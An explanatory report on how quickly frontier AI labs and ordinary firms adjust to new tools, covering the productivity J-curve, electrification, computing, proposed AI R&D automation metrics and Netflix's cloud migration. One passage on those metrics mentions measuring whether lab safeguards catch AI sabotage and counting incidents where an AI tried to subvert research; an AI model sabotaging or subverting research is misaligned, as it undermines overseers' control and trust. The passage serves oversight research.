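# Do frontier AI labs adjust to new tools faster than ordinary firms?

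## What an adjustment lag is and how it can be measured

An adjustment lag is the time between a tool becoming available to an organization and the organization getting most of the tool's potential benefit. For major past technologies, this lag lasted years, sometimes decades, because people had to learn the tool and then rebuild their work around it. Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their staff now do much of their work with AI tools the labs build themselves, mainly coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which carry out multi-step work on files and code.

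The length of the lag at AI labs affects how much more speed-up to expect from the agents they already have. If labs adjust within months, existing agents already show most of their effect on AI research, and any further speed-up has to come from better agents. If labs take years, much of the effect of existing agents is still to come, even if models stop improving. A modest speed-up today is compatible with either case. There are reasons to expect labs to adjust quickly (they are technical, make the tools and compete hard), but whether they do is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as having adjusted.

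### Complementary investment and the productivity J-curve

A tool seldom pays off unless the company that buys it also trains people, writes new procedures and rebuilds older systems. Economists call this effort complementary investment. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) explains how this investment distorts productivity statistics when a general purpose technology arrives, meaning one like electricity or computing that spreads through the whole economy and keeps improving. Early on, firms move staff and money into complementary investment. The wages count as an input, but what the staff produce, such as a new process or a better-trained workforce, mostly doesn't count as output, so measured productivity falls below its true level. Later, the new processes and training raise output with no visible new input, and statisticians record a productivity gain that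 is partly the return on the earlier, uncounted work. Plotted over time, the measurement error dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

In the working-paper version, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) give the example of a company that moves its customers to online ordering. While its staff write the ordering software and teach customers to use it, they are not making goods, and neither the know-how nor the retrained customers appear on the balance sheet. The same version has a formula for the resulting error in productivity growth:

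$$g^*_{TFP} - g_{TFP} = \sum_j \left(\frac{\lambda_j}{z_j} - 1\right)\left(\frac{z_j I_j}{Y}\right)\left(g_{I_j} - g_K\right)$$

The left side is the measurement error, which is true productivity growth minus measured growth. On the right side, *j* indexes kinds of capital, *z* is the price of a piece of equipment, and *λ* is its full value to the firm once it is in place, including complementary investment. The middle term is spending on that equipment as a share of output, and the last term is the growth rate of that spending minus the growth rate of the capital stock. The error is zero if equipment needs no complementary investment, because *λ* then equals *z*. It is also zero in the long run, when spending and the stock grow at the same rate. Otherwise, the error can be large. For example, if equipment is worth three times its price once in place, spending on it is 5 percent of output,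 and that spending grows 20 percentage points a year faster than the stock, the statistics understate productivity growth by 2 percentage points a year.

Nobody can observe *λ* directly, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer it from share prices. If investors value an extra dollar of computers inside a firm at far more than a dollar, the excess presumably reflects the value of whatever goes with the computers. One earlier estimate they cite is as high as $11.80 of market value per dollar of computer capital, with a standard error of about $4. That estimate is imprecise, and share prices also move with optimism and market power, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size. In their 2021 paper, they make this kind of adjustment for computer hardware and software and estimate that US productivity was 15.9 percent above the official level at the end of 2017, compared with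 11.3 percent at the end of 2004. By their reckoning, American firms were still in the dip decades after they first bought computers.

Within a single team, the dip is more than an accounting error, because some work goes undone. For example, a hypothetical team of 100 people produces 100 units of work a month. When the team gets a new tool, 20 people spend six months rebuilding its workflow. The other 80 carry on as before, so output falls to 80 units a month and the team loses 20 × 6 = 120 units. Everyone then returns to ordinary work, and output rises to 130 units a month. At 30 units a month above the old level, the team recovers the 120 units in four months, which is ten months after the rebuild began.

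Someone who measured output only in month three would conclude that the tool had cut productivity by a fifth. Comparing month seven with month six would show a rise of more than 60 percent, which overstates the tool's benefit. The break-even date also depends heavily on the size of the gain. If output settles at 110 instead of 130, recovery takes a year. If a better tool comes out two months after the rebuild and requires another one, the team starts the second rebuild with 60 units of lost output still to recover. This is plausible with AI models, which the labs replace every few months.

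### Electrification and business computing

Factory electrification is the standard historical example of an adjustment lag. The economic historian Paul David compared it with computing in 1990 and reviewed the dates in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David 2000). Thomas Edison introduced central generating stations in 1881. Electric motors supplied roughly 5 percent of the mechanical drive in US manufacturing in 1899, 11 percent in 1904, and more than half only in the 1920s. Manufacturing productivity surged between 1919 and 1929, about forty years after the first stations. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine 1983) reports that output per hour worked grew by 1.3 percent a year before 1919 and by 3.1 percent a year afterwards.

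Devine's history also explains the wait. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long iron shafts under the ceiling, and belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The first factories to electrify replaced the engine with a motor and kept everything else. During the 1890s, some manufacturers began to drive small groups of machines from short shafts, each with its own motor. Eventually they put a motor on every machine, an arrangement called unit drive, which let them place machines in the order the work was done and run cranes overhead.

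The main benefit of electric drive was higher output from the same factory, although salesmen at first thought it was the saving in power. Driving machines in groups typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent, but fuel made up at most about 3 percent of the cost of production, so the saving came to less than 1 percent of cost. Manufacturers who switched to unit drive often reported 20 or 30 percent more output from the same floor space, machinery and workers. These reports come from engineers who addressed technical societies around 1901 and favored electricity. Even if they greatly exaggerated the gains, rearranging the factory was worth far more than the saving in power. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, likewise attribute the acceleration in productivity after the First World War to a new way of running factories, built on electric power,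 that saved fixed capital while raising output per worker.

Forty years probably overstates how slow the factories were. According to David, the main technical components of a universal electricity supply were in place only around 1902 or 1903. The real price of power fell by just 1.3 percent a year between 1892 and 1902, then by 6.8 percent a year over the following decade. A mill owner who held back in 1895 was partly waiting for electric power to become better and cheaper. The lag from 1903 to the productivity surge was less than twenty years, which is still long. Some firms were far ahead of the average. General Electric, which made motors, was probably the first to use group drive on a large scale, at its works in Schenectady, New York, by early 1892.

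The lag was shorter for business computing, where the evidence comes from individual firms. *Computing Productivity* (Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 2003) relates growth in computer stock to growth in output at 527 large US companies between 1987 and 1994, over intervals of one year and longer. If computers had their full effect immediately, the length of the interval should make little difference. But computers contributed about as much as an ordinary investment over one year, and up to five times as much over five to seven years. In an earlier draft, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2000) attribute the rise to organizational changes that firms made alongside the computers over several years.

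Some of that pattern could be a statistical artefact. Noise in a firm's yearly computer figures lowers a one-year estimate more than a seven-year one, and this alone would make returns seem to grow with time. The draft also cites more direct evidence from a study of a wholesaler that installed a computerized inventory system. After the firm restructured how it handled stock, its productivity grew by more than 9 percent a quarter. This is only one firm, but it suggests that the five-to-seven-year wait is an average over companies that restructured at very different speeds.

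David compared the early phases of the two transitions and found that computers spread at almost the same rate as factory motors had. The share of mechanical drive supplied by motors on the factory floor grew by 26.2 percent a year from 1899 to 1914, and computers' share of the services provided by all business equipment grew by 26.4 percent a year from 1979 to 1997. These similar rates give little support to the idea that firms had learned to absorb new technology more quickly, though the match depends partly on David's choice of measures, and computers spread faster on a cruder one.

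### Four stages at which to date a lag

Measuring how many years a firm took to adjust to a tool requires picking an end point. There are at least four: first use, when some people in the organization use the tool; general use, when most of them do; reorganized work, when they have rebuilt the work around the tool; and measured output, when the organization's final output rises.

The same firm can look fast when its lag is measured to general use and slow when it is measured to any later stage. Devine describes a textile mill at Taftville, Connecticut, which by 1895 had electric motors in its basement, next to the engines they replaced. One motor drove 1,200 looms and another drove 500, through the same shafts as before. The mill had reached general use more or less in one step, a generation ahead of most of American industry, but it had not started to reorganize its work. A shoe factory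 in Maine kept running its machines from electrically driven shafts until 1962.

The invented team of 100 shows the same thing on a smaller scale. All 100 people might start using the tool in the first week, but output passes its old level only in the seventh month, and the team doesn't make up for the output it lost earlier until after the tenth. Its lag is a week, half a year or most of a year, depending on which of these is the end point.

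This gap also appears among people who write software for a living. Fichman and Kemerer (1999), in *The illusory diffusion of innovation*, compared how many organizations had acquired a software tool with how many had deployed it, and called the difference an assimilation gap. They studied relational databases, fourth-generation programming languages, and computer-aided software engineering (CASE) tools, which help developers design and write programs. The gap was significant for the databases and languages and very pronounced for CASE, which organizations bought widely but deployed sparsely, so sales figures alone would have made it look like a success. Swanson, in a review of research on how organizations take up technology, quotes their remark that any two events in the process can define such a gap. The gap between general use and measured output is therefore as legitimate to measure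 as the gap between purchase and deployment.

Mixing measures of use and output causes the most trouble when labs are compared with other firms. Published figures on the labs often give the share of code that AI writes, which is evidence of general use, while economists who study ordinary firms tend to look at output. Comparing a lab's lag until general use with an ordinary firm's lag until output rises will make the lab look fast whether or not it is.

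### Measures for AI labs

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposed 14 metrics for tracking how far AI is taking over AI research and the consequences. Four mainly concern the oversight of AI systems: tests of whether a lab's safeguards would catch sabotage, evaluations of misaligned behaviour, defect rates in AI-made work, and counts of incidents in which an AI tried to subvert research. Two measure what AI can do under test conditions. The remaining eight describe what goes on inside a lab. Most of them fit a stage of adjustment fairly naturally, though the paper did not arrange them that way.

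| Metric | What it tracks | Stage it can date | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff surveys | Researchers' own reports of AI use and speed-up, task by task | First use, general use | Reported gains may not match output |
| Distribution of computing power | How much goes to in-house AI agents, as against training and customers | General use | Market demand and efficiency gains also shift it |
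| Capital share | Computing costs as a percentage of all research spending | General use, reorganized work | Bigger training runs raise it too |
| Researchers' time | Hours on their own coding and analysis, as against directing and checking AI | Reorganized work | Misses mental effort; changes with company priorities |
| High-stakes decisions | AI's part in choices such as launching a training run | Reorganized work | Depends on subjective judgement |
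| Permission lists | Actions an AI may take, and the human approval each needs | Reorganized work | Practice may differ from the written rule |
| Researcher headcount | Number, seniority and spread of performance | Reorganized work | Funding and the job market also move it |
| Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the computing power needed for a fixed test score | Measured output | Has several possible causes |

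The two test-based metrics can also help date the end of a lag. A lag ends when an organization gets most of the benefit a tool can give, so dating its end requires some estimate of the maximum benefit. Benchmarks give a rough estimate. Trials that set teams of humans, teams of AIs and mixed teams to the same tasks would give a better one, but Chan and colleagues point out that such trials are expensive and that test tasks leave out much of real research, such as vague objectives and coordination across projects.

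Some numbers of this sort are public. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was writing more than 90 percent of the code that Anthropic merged in November 2026, and that OpenAI's research organization was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. Both labs are plainly past general use. The OpenAI ratio probably reflects reorganized work too, since a person can hardly keep nearly six workdays of agent effort going each day without changing how they work. Neither number measures output. Labs also collect most such data themselves and may define the categories differently. Chan and colleagues note that a lab that feared government intervention might understate how much it had automated.

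Measured output is the hardest stage to assign a date to, and only one row of the table measures it directly. Suppose a lab needs half as much computing power as last year for the same benchmark score. The improvement may have come from its AI tools, its researchers, better data or larger training runs. Chan and colleagues add that AI could do nearly all the tasks in a lab while progress is still limited by a single activity that needs people, such as setting the direction of research. The metrics would then show heavy automation with no matching acceleration.

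From outside, a lab short of research direction looks much like one in the dip of a J-curve. Output in the dip rises once the lab finishes rebuilding, whereas a bottleneck in research direction holds output down until somebody finds a way around it. Records of how researchers spend their time would help tell the two apart, because a lab in the dip has many people working on tooling and new procedures, and a lab short of research direction may not.

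## Why frontier labs might adjust quickly, and why they might not

Frontier labs could have a shorter adjustment lag because they are small, have highly technical staff, build the tools themselves, and compete intensely. The lag could also be shorter for any firm, because coding agents may be easier to adopt than electric motors or cloud computing were. All five arguments are plausible, but they lead to different predictions, so we can use evidence from companies to distinguish some of them.

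### Small companies with technical staff

A small company has fewer people to train and fewer departments whose procedures have to change together. A lab that wants agents to launch experiments without a person's approval may need to convince only a handful of people, while a bank would need to convince several committees. In McKinsey's *Elad Gil on the future of AI*, the investor says this is the usual pattern, with Silicon Valley start-ups adopting the internet, mobile phones and the cloud early and everyone else taking about another ten years. If size explains the difference, a lab should take longer to adjust as it hires, and a small lab should reorganize its work sooner than a large one with similar tools.

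Headcount is a poor guide to how much a lab would have to rebuild, though. *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026) calls building a leading language model incredibly complex and says it is becoming more so. Much of the skill lies in making many separate improvements work together in one model, so changing one part of the process can disrupt the others, however few people are involved. Gil recalls that even some early adopters needed a decade to turn a new technology into a great product. This is an investor's recollection, not a measurement, but it fits the long delay in factories between first using a technology and seeing its effect in measured output. The argument that labs adjust quickly because they are small also fits Google DeepMind poorly, since it belongs to one of the largest companies in the world.

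The argument that technical staff help labs adjust faster has a longer history. Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, proposed that better-educated managers introduce new techniques sooner. Their evidence was that American farmers with more schooling tended to adopt useful innovations first. These farmers could follow the technical journals and tell promising ideas from bad ones, so trying something new was less risky for them. A farmer with less schooling did better to wait until a neighbor had succeeded. By the same logic, a lab's engineers can judge within days whether to trust a new agent's work, while a company without such staff waits for someone else's results.

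Nelson and Phelps conceded that some of the correlation might be spurious, because prosperous and progressive families could better afford to educate their children. A similar doubt applies to the labs, which have money as well as skill and can run agents on a scale few other companies would pay for.

If labs adjust quickly because of their employees' skill, engineers at ordinary software companies should adjust almost as fast as engineers at labs, and a lab's engineers should be well ahead of its lawyers and recruiters. A large lead for labs over ordinary software companies would point to some other cause. Skill also helps a person learn a tool, but one person can't rearrange a company's work. For example, the organizations that bought CASE tools and then barely deployed them had plenty of programmers.

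### Building the tools and racing to improve them

Frontier labs often use new models for their own research before releasing them to the public, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They can also alter an agent that doesn't suit their work, whereas a customer has to ask for the change and wait.

Early access to a tool lets a lab start adjusting sooner, but only the power to alter the tool shortens the lag. Suppose a lab gets a model two months before its customers, and both need six months to get most of the benefit. The lab finishes two months ahead, but its lag is also six months. A fair comparison would therefore look at each group the same number of months after it got the model. If the lab's lead disappears on that comparison, it came only from early access. A lab should also adjust faster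 to its own agent than to a rival's, because it can alter only its own.

But much of what delays reorganization lies outside the tool. Someone has to decide who reviews an agent's changes, which experiments should get computing power, and what an agent may do unsupervised. A lab can't settle any of these questions by owning the agent's source code. The people best able to fit an agent to the lab's own work are probably also building its next version for customers. Google, Microsoft, Facebook and Amazon all built tools for large technical staffs, so their history is a partial test of whether toolmakers adjust quickly.

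Competition should also push labs to adjust quickly. A lab that ignores a useful agent can fall behind within months, whereas a regional insurer might lose nothing for years. But a lab can also fall behind by taking time away from its next model. Suppose the invented team of 100 people, 20 of whom spend six months rebuilding its workflow, has a model due in four months. It will put 320 units of work into that model instead of 400, and the rebuild won't help until after the launch. A sensible manager might let everyone use the agent freely and postpone the rebuild, then face the same choice before the following launch.

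Competition therefore probably shortens the lag before labs use new tools widely, which takes little effort, but may lengthen the lag before they reorganize work around them. If so, we would expect labs to use agents very heavily while their procedures hardly change, and to concentrate any reorganizing just after big releases. A rich lab can reduce the conflict between releases and reorganizing by hiring a separate team for the latter, but the team would need some people who already know how the lab works, and the lab can't hire those from outside.

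### An agent that works in the existing code

To move to the cloud properly, companies had to rebuild systems designed for their own servers. A coding agent needs much less preparation. It opens the files as they are, runs whatever tests exist, and submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague can review like any other. Unlike an electric motor, which could not help rearrange a factory, a coding agent can also carry out part of the complementary investment, such as writing missing tests, documenting old code, and converting awkward manual steps into scripts that other agents can run.

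New AI capabilities also reach users at once. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) contrasts this with dial-up internet, which households adopted gradually as computers became cheaper and websites more numerous. Narayanan and Kapoor think immediate access has probably made diffusion only slightly faster, because access is one of many steps.

If the tool is the main reason for quick adjustment, ordinary companies should adjust quickly too. Each new version of an agent should also take less time to adjust to than the last, because it can do more of the adjusting itself. If only labs adjust quickly, the main reason must be something about the labs.

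When a new tool fits easily into a company's existing process, the company can end up keeping that process. The mill at Taftville used new motors to turn its old shafts. Similarly, a company can add an agent to its existing review process and only make the review queue longer. The agent can draft a new procedure, but the people whose jobs would change still have to agree to it.

### Who expects short lags

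Few people have argued in detail that labs will adjust quickly. More often the idea is a premise of a larger forecast. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on the website Second Thoughts, summarizes it as a story in which a lab develops superintelligence in relative isolation from the rest of the world. That leaves little room for years of slow adjustment inside the lab.

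In a debate with the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the foundation Open Philanthropy, worried that AI companies would apply their systems almost entirely to further AI research, and that a drastic transition might take only a few years and surprise people outside (Cotra and Narayanan, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, 2025). She accepted that AI would be slow to replace every job, because the most cautious adopters, in fields such as medicine and law, would hold it back. But she was asking where the first explosive consequences would appear, and caution in those fields doesn't limit how an AI company runs its own research. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in October 2025, she argued that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI automates AI research and progress accelerates dramatically, may be approaching.

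This is a good argument that labs won't have to wait for anyone else, but it is weaker evidence about how long they will take to reorganize themselves. Cotra didn't quantify that time.

Lambert says that AI tools are abruptly transforming engineering and research jobs, which suggests a short lag before work is reorganized, yet he expects progress to be closer to linear than exponential. Agents are good at improving one number, such as a model's error on a test set, while the best researchers balance many aims. He thinks that adding more agents and computing power brings more repetition and waste. He also estimates that over 90 percent of the challenge in post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a model's behavior, lies in the last 1 to 3 percent of performance. On this view, a lab could adjust within months and still speed up only modestly, because the possible gains from the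 tools are smaller.

### The case that organizational change sets the pace

The best-known argument for long lags is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI with electricity and the internet and expect its transformative effects to take decades. They divide the process into four stages, each with its own limits on speed: invention of new methods, development of products, adoption by users, and diffusion through the economy, during which organizations, laws and habits change.

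In the later guide, Narayanan and Kapoor separate the time people need to learn a tool from the time organizations need to change. People's habits change slowly but fairly predictably. Organizational change often requires many parties to act together, and nobody can predict how long that will take. Their example is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous costs of not modernizing.

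They also warn against treating access to a tool as evidence that it is widely used. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of its users chose one on any given day. In slides for a talk on the essay, Narayanan compared the 40 percent of US adults who used generative AI with the share of working hours spent using it, which was only 0.5 to 3.5 percent.

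In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan kept to this position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, at a pace that depends more on human and organizational change than on capability. They take seriously the possibility that AI research will be automated, but they see a growing gap between tasks with easily checked answers, where AI has improved rapidly, and open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

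Most of this concerns society as a whole, and labs could adjust quickly even if society adjusts slowly. In the 2025 debate, Narayanan predicted that the effect on the rest of the world would be gradual whatever happened inside AI companies. A lab needs no license to change how it writes code, and it doesn't need many parties to agree first, as modernizing air traffic control does. An argument that labs will also be slow must rest on something other than regulators and reluctant customers.

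In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) focus on software engineering because AI is most capable there, companies have adopted it exceptionally fast, and few regulations stand in the way. They divide the work into three stages, which are deciding what to build, building it, and delivering the result. Agents compress the second stage, but better models alone won't compress the other two.

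Narayanan extended the point to labs in a September 2026 note on a chart of Anthropic's progress in automating its own work. He argued that delegating a task to AI falls short of automating it, that automating tasks falls short of automating a whole process, and that even automating a whole process may not speed up progress. He observed that AI already writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet they ship software only moderately faster, and the benefit to users is unclear. He expects AI to take over whatever people understand well enough to specify as a task. But he expects a human bottleneck to remain, because people will keep the essential work between those tasks, which is hard to formalize.

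These arguments mix a claim about how long adjustment takes with a claim about how much output can eventually rise. Suppose execution takes 60 percent of a team's time and agents reduce that to zero. The team can then do at most 2.5 times as much, because the other 40 percent of the work still takes as long as before. A team that adjusted instantly would reach that maximum on the first day, while a slow one would take years. Narayanan's evidence from software companies is consistent with either a delay or a ceiling, because the dip of a J-curve and a lasting bottleneck look alike at first. Tracking whether output keeps rising for years with the same agents would help to distinguish them.

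Narayanan told Cotra that it would be really strong evidence, and would substantially change his views, if AI companies turned out to be rapidly giving AI systems authority over broad areas, such as leading teams and making purchasing decisions. The large share of code that AI writes at Anthropic doesn't meet this test, because it doesn't show that work has been reorganized. An estimate of AI's effect on output bears more directly on his case. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that METR, an organization that evaluates AI, attributed most of a recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI assistance, though with substantial uncertainty.

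### What a delay costs

When tools improve quickly, even a few months of delay can be expensive. The following numbers are an illustration and not an estimate for any company. Suppose the gain that the best tools offer, meaning the extra output they make possible, doubles every *T* months. A firm that runs *d* months behind has today the gain that tools offered *d* months ago, so its share of the current gain is

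$$\text{share} = 2^{-d/T}$$

With *T* = 6, a firm three months behind gets 71 percent of the current gain, and a firm 36 months behind gets less than 2 percent.

A fixed delay is a harsh assumption, because it means that a firm three years behind gets nothing at all from any newer tool. Nelson and Phelps, whose two models are the source of this arithmetic, preferred to let firms close the gap gradually. If *A* is the gain a firm gets and *G* is the gain on offer, the firm closes a fraction 1/*τ* of the gap each month:

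$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \frac{G - A}{\tau}$$

The gain on offer grows at the rate *g* = ln 2/*T*. In the long run the firm's gain grows at that rate too, so it settles at a constant share of *G*. Substituting *A* = share × *G* into the equation gives *g* × share = (1 − share)/*τ*, and therefore

$$\text{share} = \frac{1}{1 + g\tau}$$

| Lag in months (*d* or *τ*) | Fixed delay, *T* = 6 | Gradual closing, *T* = 6 | Fixed delay, *T* = 24 | Gradual closing, *T* = 24 |
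|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 71% | 74% | 92% | 92% |
| 12 | 25% | 42% | 71% | 74% |
| 36 | 1.6% | 19% | 35% | 49% |

The two models nearly agree for short lags but differ a great deal for long ones, because gradual closing is equivalent to a mixture of delays that average *τ* months. Some parts of the firm adopt a new tool almost immediately, and when tools improve this fast, those parts account for most of the gain. With *T* = 6, a firm with a *τ* of 36 months does as well as one with a fixed delay of about 14 months. Real companies, with a few keen teams and many slow ones, probably look more like the gradual model.

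The right-hand columns show that the same lag does much less harm when tools improve slowly. In Nelson and Phelps's models, education is likewise more valuable the faster technology advances. If labs' tools really double in value every few months, adjusting quickly is worth far more to a lab than it was to a mill owner in 1895.

In both models, a constant lag reduces the size of the gain but doesn't change its growth rate. If tools offer a gain of 100 now, 200 in six months and 400 in a year, a firm three months behind gets 71, 141 and 283, while a firm 36 months behind gets about 1.6, 3.1 and 6.3. Both firms' gains double every six months, as the tools' do. A firm's gain grows at a different rate from the tools' only while its lag is changing. If the lag shrinks by half a month every month, the gain grows one and a half times as fast as the tools improve, until the lag stops shrinking. A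 lab that was catching up with its own tools could therefore see its gain grow faster for a while and then slow down, even though the tools improved at a constant pace.

The result depends on Nelson and Phelps's assumption that technology advances regardless of what any single firm does with it. This assumption suits most firms better than it suits labs. It is nearly true of an insurance company, which buys agents that other companies improve. But a lab uses its agents to develop the next agents, so a long lag means less research now and possibly a longer wait for each doubling. In that case, the lag would reduce the growth rate as well as the level. The size of the reduction would depend on how much AI progress comes from labs using their own tools, and how much comes from more chips and researchers.

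## Netflix and the move to cloud computing

When Netflix moved to the cloud, it had several of the advantages that frontier labs have now. It was small, its staff were highly technical, and demand was growing so fast that delay was damaging. The move still took more than seven years. Cloud computing means renting processing power and storage over the internet from a provider that runs the machines. Netflix rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest provider, which had sold such services since 2006.

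### From the 2008 failure to the last data center

Netflix dates the start of its migration to the cloud to August 2008, when a corrupted database stopped it from shipping DVDs for three days. Renting out DVDs by mail was still its main business, and it had begun streaming only the year before. The database failed after staff installed new firmware on the disks that held it, according to Increment's *Case studies in cloud migration*, a magazine article that quotes several people involved. Bigger machines weren't helping. One server that cost $5 million crashed immediately because its extra capacity used up the available database connections faster. In October 2008, chief product officer Neil Hunt and about a dozen engineers began to plan the move. The company's only data center was also running short of power, cooling and space, according to slides by Anand (2011), a Netflix engineer.

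Adrian Cockcroft, who directed architecture for Netflix's cloud systems, described the migration in a February 2012 interview with the magazine *;login:*. During 2009, Netflix tried the cloud on pilot projects and on work that customers never saw, such as encoding video and analyzing logs. In early 2010, it began to move customer-facing software, starting with the parts with the fewest dependencies. Netflix went from running no customer traffic on AWS to serving most of its members from there in a year, according to its *Four Reasons We Choose Amazon’s Cloud as Our Computing Platform* (2010).

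At first, Netflix kept its data in both its data center and the cloud, and a program copied changes between them. During 2011, Netflix gradually moved the authoritative copies to the cloud. That October, *The Global Netflix Platform* (Cockcroft, 2011) described the website as roughly 100 percent cloud, with billing and some US logistics still in the data center.

The rest took another four years. The system for analyzing large data sets moved in 2013, according to InformationWeek's *Netflix Completes Its Cloud Journey*, and by the start of 2015 only billing and the management of customer and employee data were left. Billing was hard to move because the records went back to 1997 and changed every minute, customers were not supposed to notice any interruption, and the new system had to satisfy the financial controls that US law imposes on public companies (Netflix, 2016). The last big transfer,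 on January 4, 2016, moved 8 terabytes of billing data from an Oracle database to a MySQL database on AWS, according to Handa's slides on the project. Netflix announced in February that it had finished, but this covered only streaming. The DVD business kept its data center, according to *Netflix Finishes Its Cloud Transition* (Darrow, 2016).

### What Netflix rebuilt

Netflix moved to Amazon's machines by rebuilding its system one piece at a time while running the old and new systems side by side. It replaced one very large program with hundreds of small services, each of which a team could change without waiting for the others. Copying the existing programs over, which engineers call a forklift migration, would have been easy, but Hunt rejected it because it would have brought along "a lot of bad architecture and a lot of bad habits".

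Netflix also had to change its databases. A relational database like Oracle's keeps information in linked tables, usually on one powerful server, and combines the tables on request. Netflix moved most of its data to NoSQL databases, which spread copies over many ordinary machines. One of these, Cassandra, kept three copies of everything in separate buildings. A program could read one copy in about a millisecond and risk getting outdated data, or take about three milliseconds to check that two copies matched. Cassandra didn't combine tables, so programmers had to do that in their own code. Netflix therefore had to rewrite much of the software that used its databases.

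Netflix also had to change how it dealt with failures. In a data center, engineers try to keep every machine running, but a rented machine can disappear at any moment. Netflix (2011) describes a tool called Chaos Monkey, which shut down live servers at random during the working day while engineers stood by to fix whatever broke. Ruslan Meshenberg, who joined the migration in 2011, told Increment that the early runs were painful because so many systems failed. In July 2011 the company still described its tolerance of faults as a work in progress and had only planned several related tools. Netflix had moved to the cloud to become more reliable, but nearly the whole website was running there three months later, before the company had gained much of that benefit. On Christmas Eve 2012, a change at AWS still took Netflix offline across North America.

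Before Netflix moved to the cloud, its teams needed budget approval for hardware, waited weeks for it to arrive, and released software on a centrally coordinated schedule. After the move, they got servers themselves and released software when it was ready. Other software companies were also adopting this way of working.

Learning to use the cloud seems to have taken much less time than any of this. Netflix's training course lasted one day, half of it practical, and by October 2011 the company had run it five times for 20 to 45 people each. That is 100 to 225 places, at a company with 200 to 300 engineers. A one-day course can't have taught everything, and Netflix's *5 Lessons We've Learned Using AWS* (2010) warns engineers to expect to "unlearn a lot". But training is unlikely to account for more than a small part of the seven years.

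The complementary investment was far larger. Netflix had a cloud systems team of more than 50 people, who built tools for launching servers, tracking costs, managing security keys and finding services on the network. If the engineer count is right, this was roughly a fifth of the engineering staff. The hypothetical team of 100 diverted the same share to its rebuild, but for six months rather than years. Netflix would have employed some of the 50 to run the old data center anyway, so the extra cost was less than the cost of the whole team.

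Netflix built many of these tools because it couldn't buy them. Izrailevsky (2011), in *Why Netflix Picked Amazon SimpleDB, Hadoop/HBase, and Cassandra*, wrote that the company was paying a "steep pioneer tax" on databases that were still maturing. It started with Amazon's SimpleDB, outgrew it, and by late 2011 was moving to Cassandra, so it changed some of its storage twice within about two years. All Things Distributed's *Amazon DynamoDB* (2012) announced a NoSQL database that Amazon would run for its customers, but by then Netflix had already built its own setup. At the end of the migration, Netflix again needed a database before Amazon's was ready. Aurora had enough storage for billing but was still in beta, according to a Netflix post quoted by the blog Curated SQL.

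### Dating the four stages

| Stage | Evidence at Netflix | Date | Time since August 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First use | Pilot projects, video encoding, log analysis | 2009 | About a year or less |
| General use | Most member traffic on AWS | December 2010 | A little over 2 years |
| Reorganized work | All customer-facing services moved and rebuilt | By the end of 2014 | About 6 years |
| Measured output | More streaming capacity, then higher reliability | Capacity from about the end of 2010; reliability later | Over 2 years for capacity |

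Each lag is about two years longer if we count from 2006, when AWS went on sale. General use here means traffic, since few employees use a server directly. The second and third stages overlapped because Netflix rebuilt each service while moving it.

When the cloud began to improve Netflix's output depends on which benefit we count. Hours of viewing grew about a thousandfold between the end of 2007 and the end of 2015, but streaming was becoming popular anyway, so that growth doesn't measure what the cloud contributed. The number of requests reaching Netflix from its apps and devices is a better clue. It grew 37-fold between January 2010 and January 2011, and near the end of 2010 it passed what the data center could handle. From then on, Netflix could not have served its customers without either the cloud or a lot of new data center buildings. Reliability improved more slowly. By 2016 the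 company was approaching its goal of being available 99.99 percent of the time, or less than an hour of failure a year.

Netflix took seven years to finish the last piece of the move, but it had a large part of the benefit well before that. Its adjustment lag, measured from the 2008 decision, was probably three to six years.

### How quickly other firms bought cloud services

Netflix moved to cloud computing early. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, asks firms with ten or more staff whether they pay for cloud services, and 53% did in 2025 (EUbusiness, *53% of EU enterprises used paid cloud services in 2025*). Interoperable Europe (a European Commission website), DataCentreNews UK and Computer Weekly also report Eurostat's results.

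| Year | Information and communication firms | All sectors |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 45% | 19% |
| 2018 | 64% | 26% |
| 2025 | 83% | 53% |

In 2014, 27 percent of professional, scientific and technical firms used cloud computing, the second-highest share of any sector. The sectors below them ranged from 14 to 20 percent. If cloud use in the information and communication sector grew steadily between the first two surveys, it passed 53 percent around late 2015, about a decade ahead of the average European firm. That is close to the ten-year lag that Elad Gil remembered for everyone outside Silicon Valley. However, the sector includes publishers, broadcasters and telephone companies as well as software firms.

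These figures show when firms first bought any cloud service, however minor. In 2025, 85 percent of firms that bought cloud services used them for e-mail and 72 percent for office software. Only 28 percent rented computing power to run their own software, which comes to about 15 percent of all firms. Most of the companies that Eurostat counts as cloud users have not moved their own software to the cloud as Netflix did, and many never needed to.

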